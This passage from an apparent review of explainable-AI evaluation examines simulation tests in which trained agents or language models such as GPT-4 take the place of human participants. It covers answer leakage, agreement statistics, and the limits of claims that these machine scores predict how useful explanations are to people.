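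The evidence from the income classifier is weaker than it looks. Hase and Bansal's participants had explanations only for the examples they studied, while the agent also had them for the test items. The LIME explanations also included the prediction of LIME's own simple model, which nearly reveals the answer. With LIME's weights alone, the agent's accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% it reached with Anchor. The difference between those last two scores is within the error margins, but LIME's earlier lead over Anchor had depended on the included prediction.

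The SimEvals researchers criticise the student-teacher test for not trying to reproduce what participants in a user study would see. They add that Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworkers got results that differed significantly from the student models'. The criticism of the design is fair, but the workers' results are poor support for it, since the differences between the three cohorts could easily be due to chance.

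SimEvals also shows the agent explanations at test time, which gives up the student-teacher test's main protection. This is reasonable for some uses, such as when an engineer is looking for faulty data. She will have the explanations in front of her, so the agent should have them too. But when the task is to predict the teacher's output, showing the explanations brings back answer leakage.

The researchers advise ignoring small differences between agents, because these may not carry over to people. By that standard, the 3-point advantage of attention over random marks in the student-teacher test would not justify a prediction about people. Agents are more useful for ruling methods out. If an explanation does not help an agent after 1,000 examples, there is reason to expect it to help people little, although the researchers note that people still learn better than machines from some kinds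 of data.

In one test with images, a trained agent had to judge whether a dog-breed classifier had learned from wrongly labelled photos. The agent scored only 50% to 65% when given heat maps of important pixels, but above 95% when given the classifier's predicted breed. People in an earlier user study by another group had also relied on the predicted breed.

### Language models in place of participants

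A language model prompted to act as the judge needs no training run and no participants. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human simulators in its experiments. Each simulator, human or GPT-4, read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then judged whether these implied an answer to a follow-up question. If they implied none, the follow-up did not count. The table gives Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

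| Task | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | GPT-3 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when choosing between replies, people agreed so little that this standard is easy to meet. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 for that task and kept human simulators for the yes-or-no questions.

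Framing the task as logical implication was meant to make people's answers more uniform. It also removes much of what makes people hard to imitate, such as forgetting the examples or letting their own opinion of the right answer interfere. GPT-4's agreement with people shows that it could read an explanation much as they do, but not that it would learn a model's habits as they do.

In their January 2026 study, Hong and Roth gave similar questions to 28 students and to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15, averaged over three teachers. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 2 points.

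These gains are not directly comparable, because the language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth scored as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose yes or no. With GPT-4 as the teacher, as it was for the students, GPT-4.1 gained about 17 points on average. The share of questions it answered also rose by about 17 points, while its accuracy on those questions rose by less than 3. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, it would have gained only 8 or 9 points.

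If the students' guesses are independent, their gain is uncertain by about 5 points either way. GPT-4.1 therefore probably benefited more than they did, but by much less than the published averages suggest.

Agreement on individual questions was low. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the students 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 did so 57% of the time in both conditions, averaged over the seven types of follow-up question. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The more capable model did not match the students more often, and explanations did not increase agreement for either model.

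The language models and the students also gained most on different types of question. The students gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts to the original question. GPT-4.1 gained least on those, 1 or 2 points, because it could already predict most of the answers. Each of the students' figures comes from 100 guesses per condition, so the ranking of their gains across question types is uncertain.

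The students' written reasons suggest that they did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Some guessed correctly without the explanation, then changed their answers because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the teacher's answer.

Other fields have also tried to simulate participants. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of software that learns a user's preferred writing style. They found hints of bias and shallow judgement that kept GPT-4o from simulating people accurately. They treat the work as a case study in research design and draw no general conclusion about simulated participants.

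### Information for which reader

Researchers can also use the score without making any claim about people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses language models as simulators and scores explanations by the share of the simulator's errors they remove. It presents this score as a measure of predictive information. It also reports that models benefit from privileged access to knowledge about themselves, which would mean their explanations contain something an outside observer could not supply.

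This claim is easier to support. If a gain survives the controls for leakage, random marks and task shortcuts, the explanations contained something the simulator could use to predict the teacher. But the score depends on the reader as well as on the information in the explanation. A model's full weights help only a reader that can run them, and the student in Hase and Bansal's number puzzle learned less from the more precise of two accurate explanations.

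A simulator's gain from an explanation is a lower bound on the information the explanation contains, since a different reader may extract more. An explanation may still be informative when the gain is zero, because the simulator may hardly have used it, as Poché and colleagues suspect of their prompted simulators.

### Treating the human claim as settled

Sun and colleagues, citing Pruthi and colleagues, write that earlier studies showed an automated agent can approximate human understanding in simulation tests. They also refer to an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. On this basis, they use their agents' scores to estimate how useful each type of explanation would be to people.

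Pruthi and colleagues did not show that a machine student can stand in for a person, since their one experiment with people did not reproduce the students' ranking. Hase and colleagues also found no clear link between crowd ratings and their adjusted score, and Chen and colleagues found almost none between plausibility ratings and how accurately people made predictions.

Better support for using a machine student in place of a person comes from the correlation of 0.29 between T5 and the three researchers, and from the large gaps that SimEvals reproduced. Neither result comes from a student that learns from explanations and then works without them. Sun and colleagues' agents do not work that way either, because they see explanations during the test. Phrase pairs may well be the most useful highlights for people, but these scores cannot establish that.

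Hong and Roth introduce their language-model judges by citing earlier work that found high agreement with people. When they measured agreement on their own task, it was 60%.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that reprints Sun and colleagues' paper, includes a study of how evidence and explanations help people check a fact-checking model's verdicts. That study uses written explanations, so it does not test the agents' scores for highlighted words.
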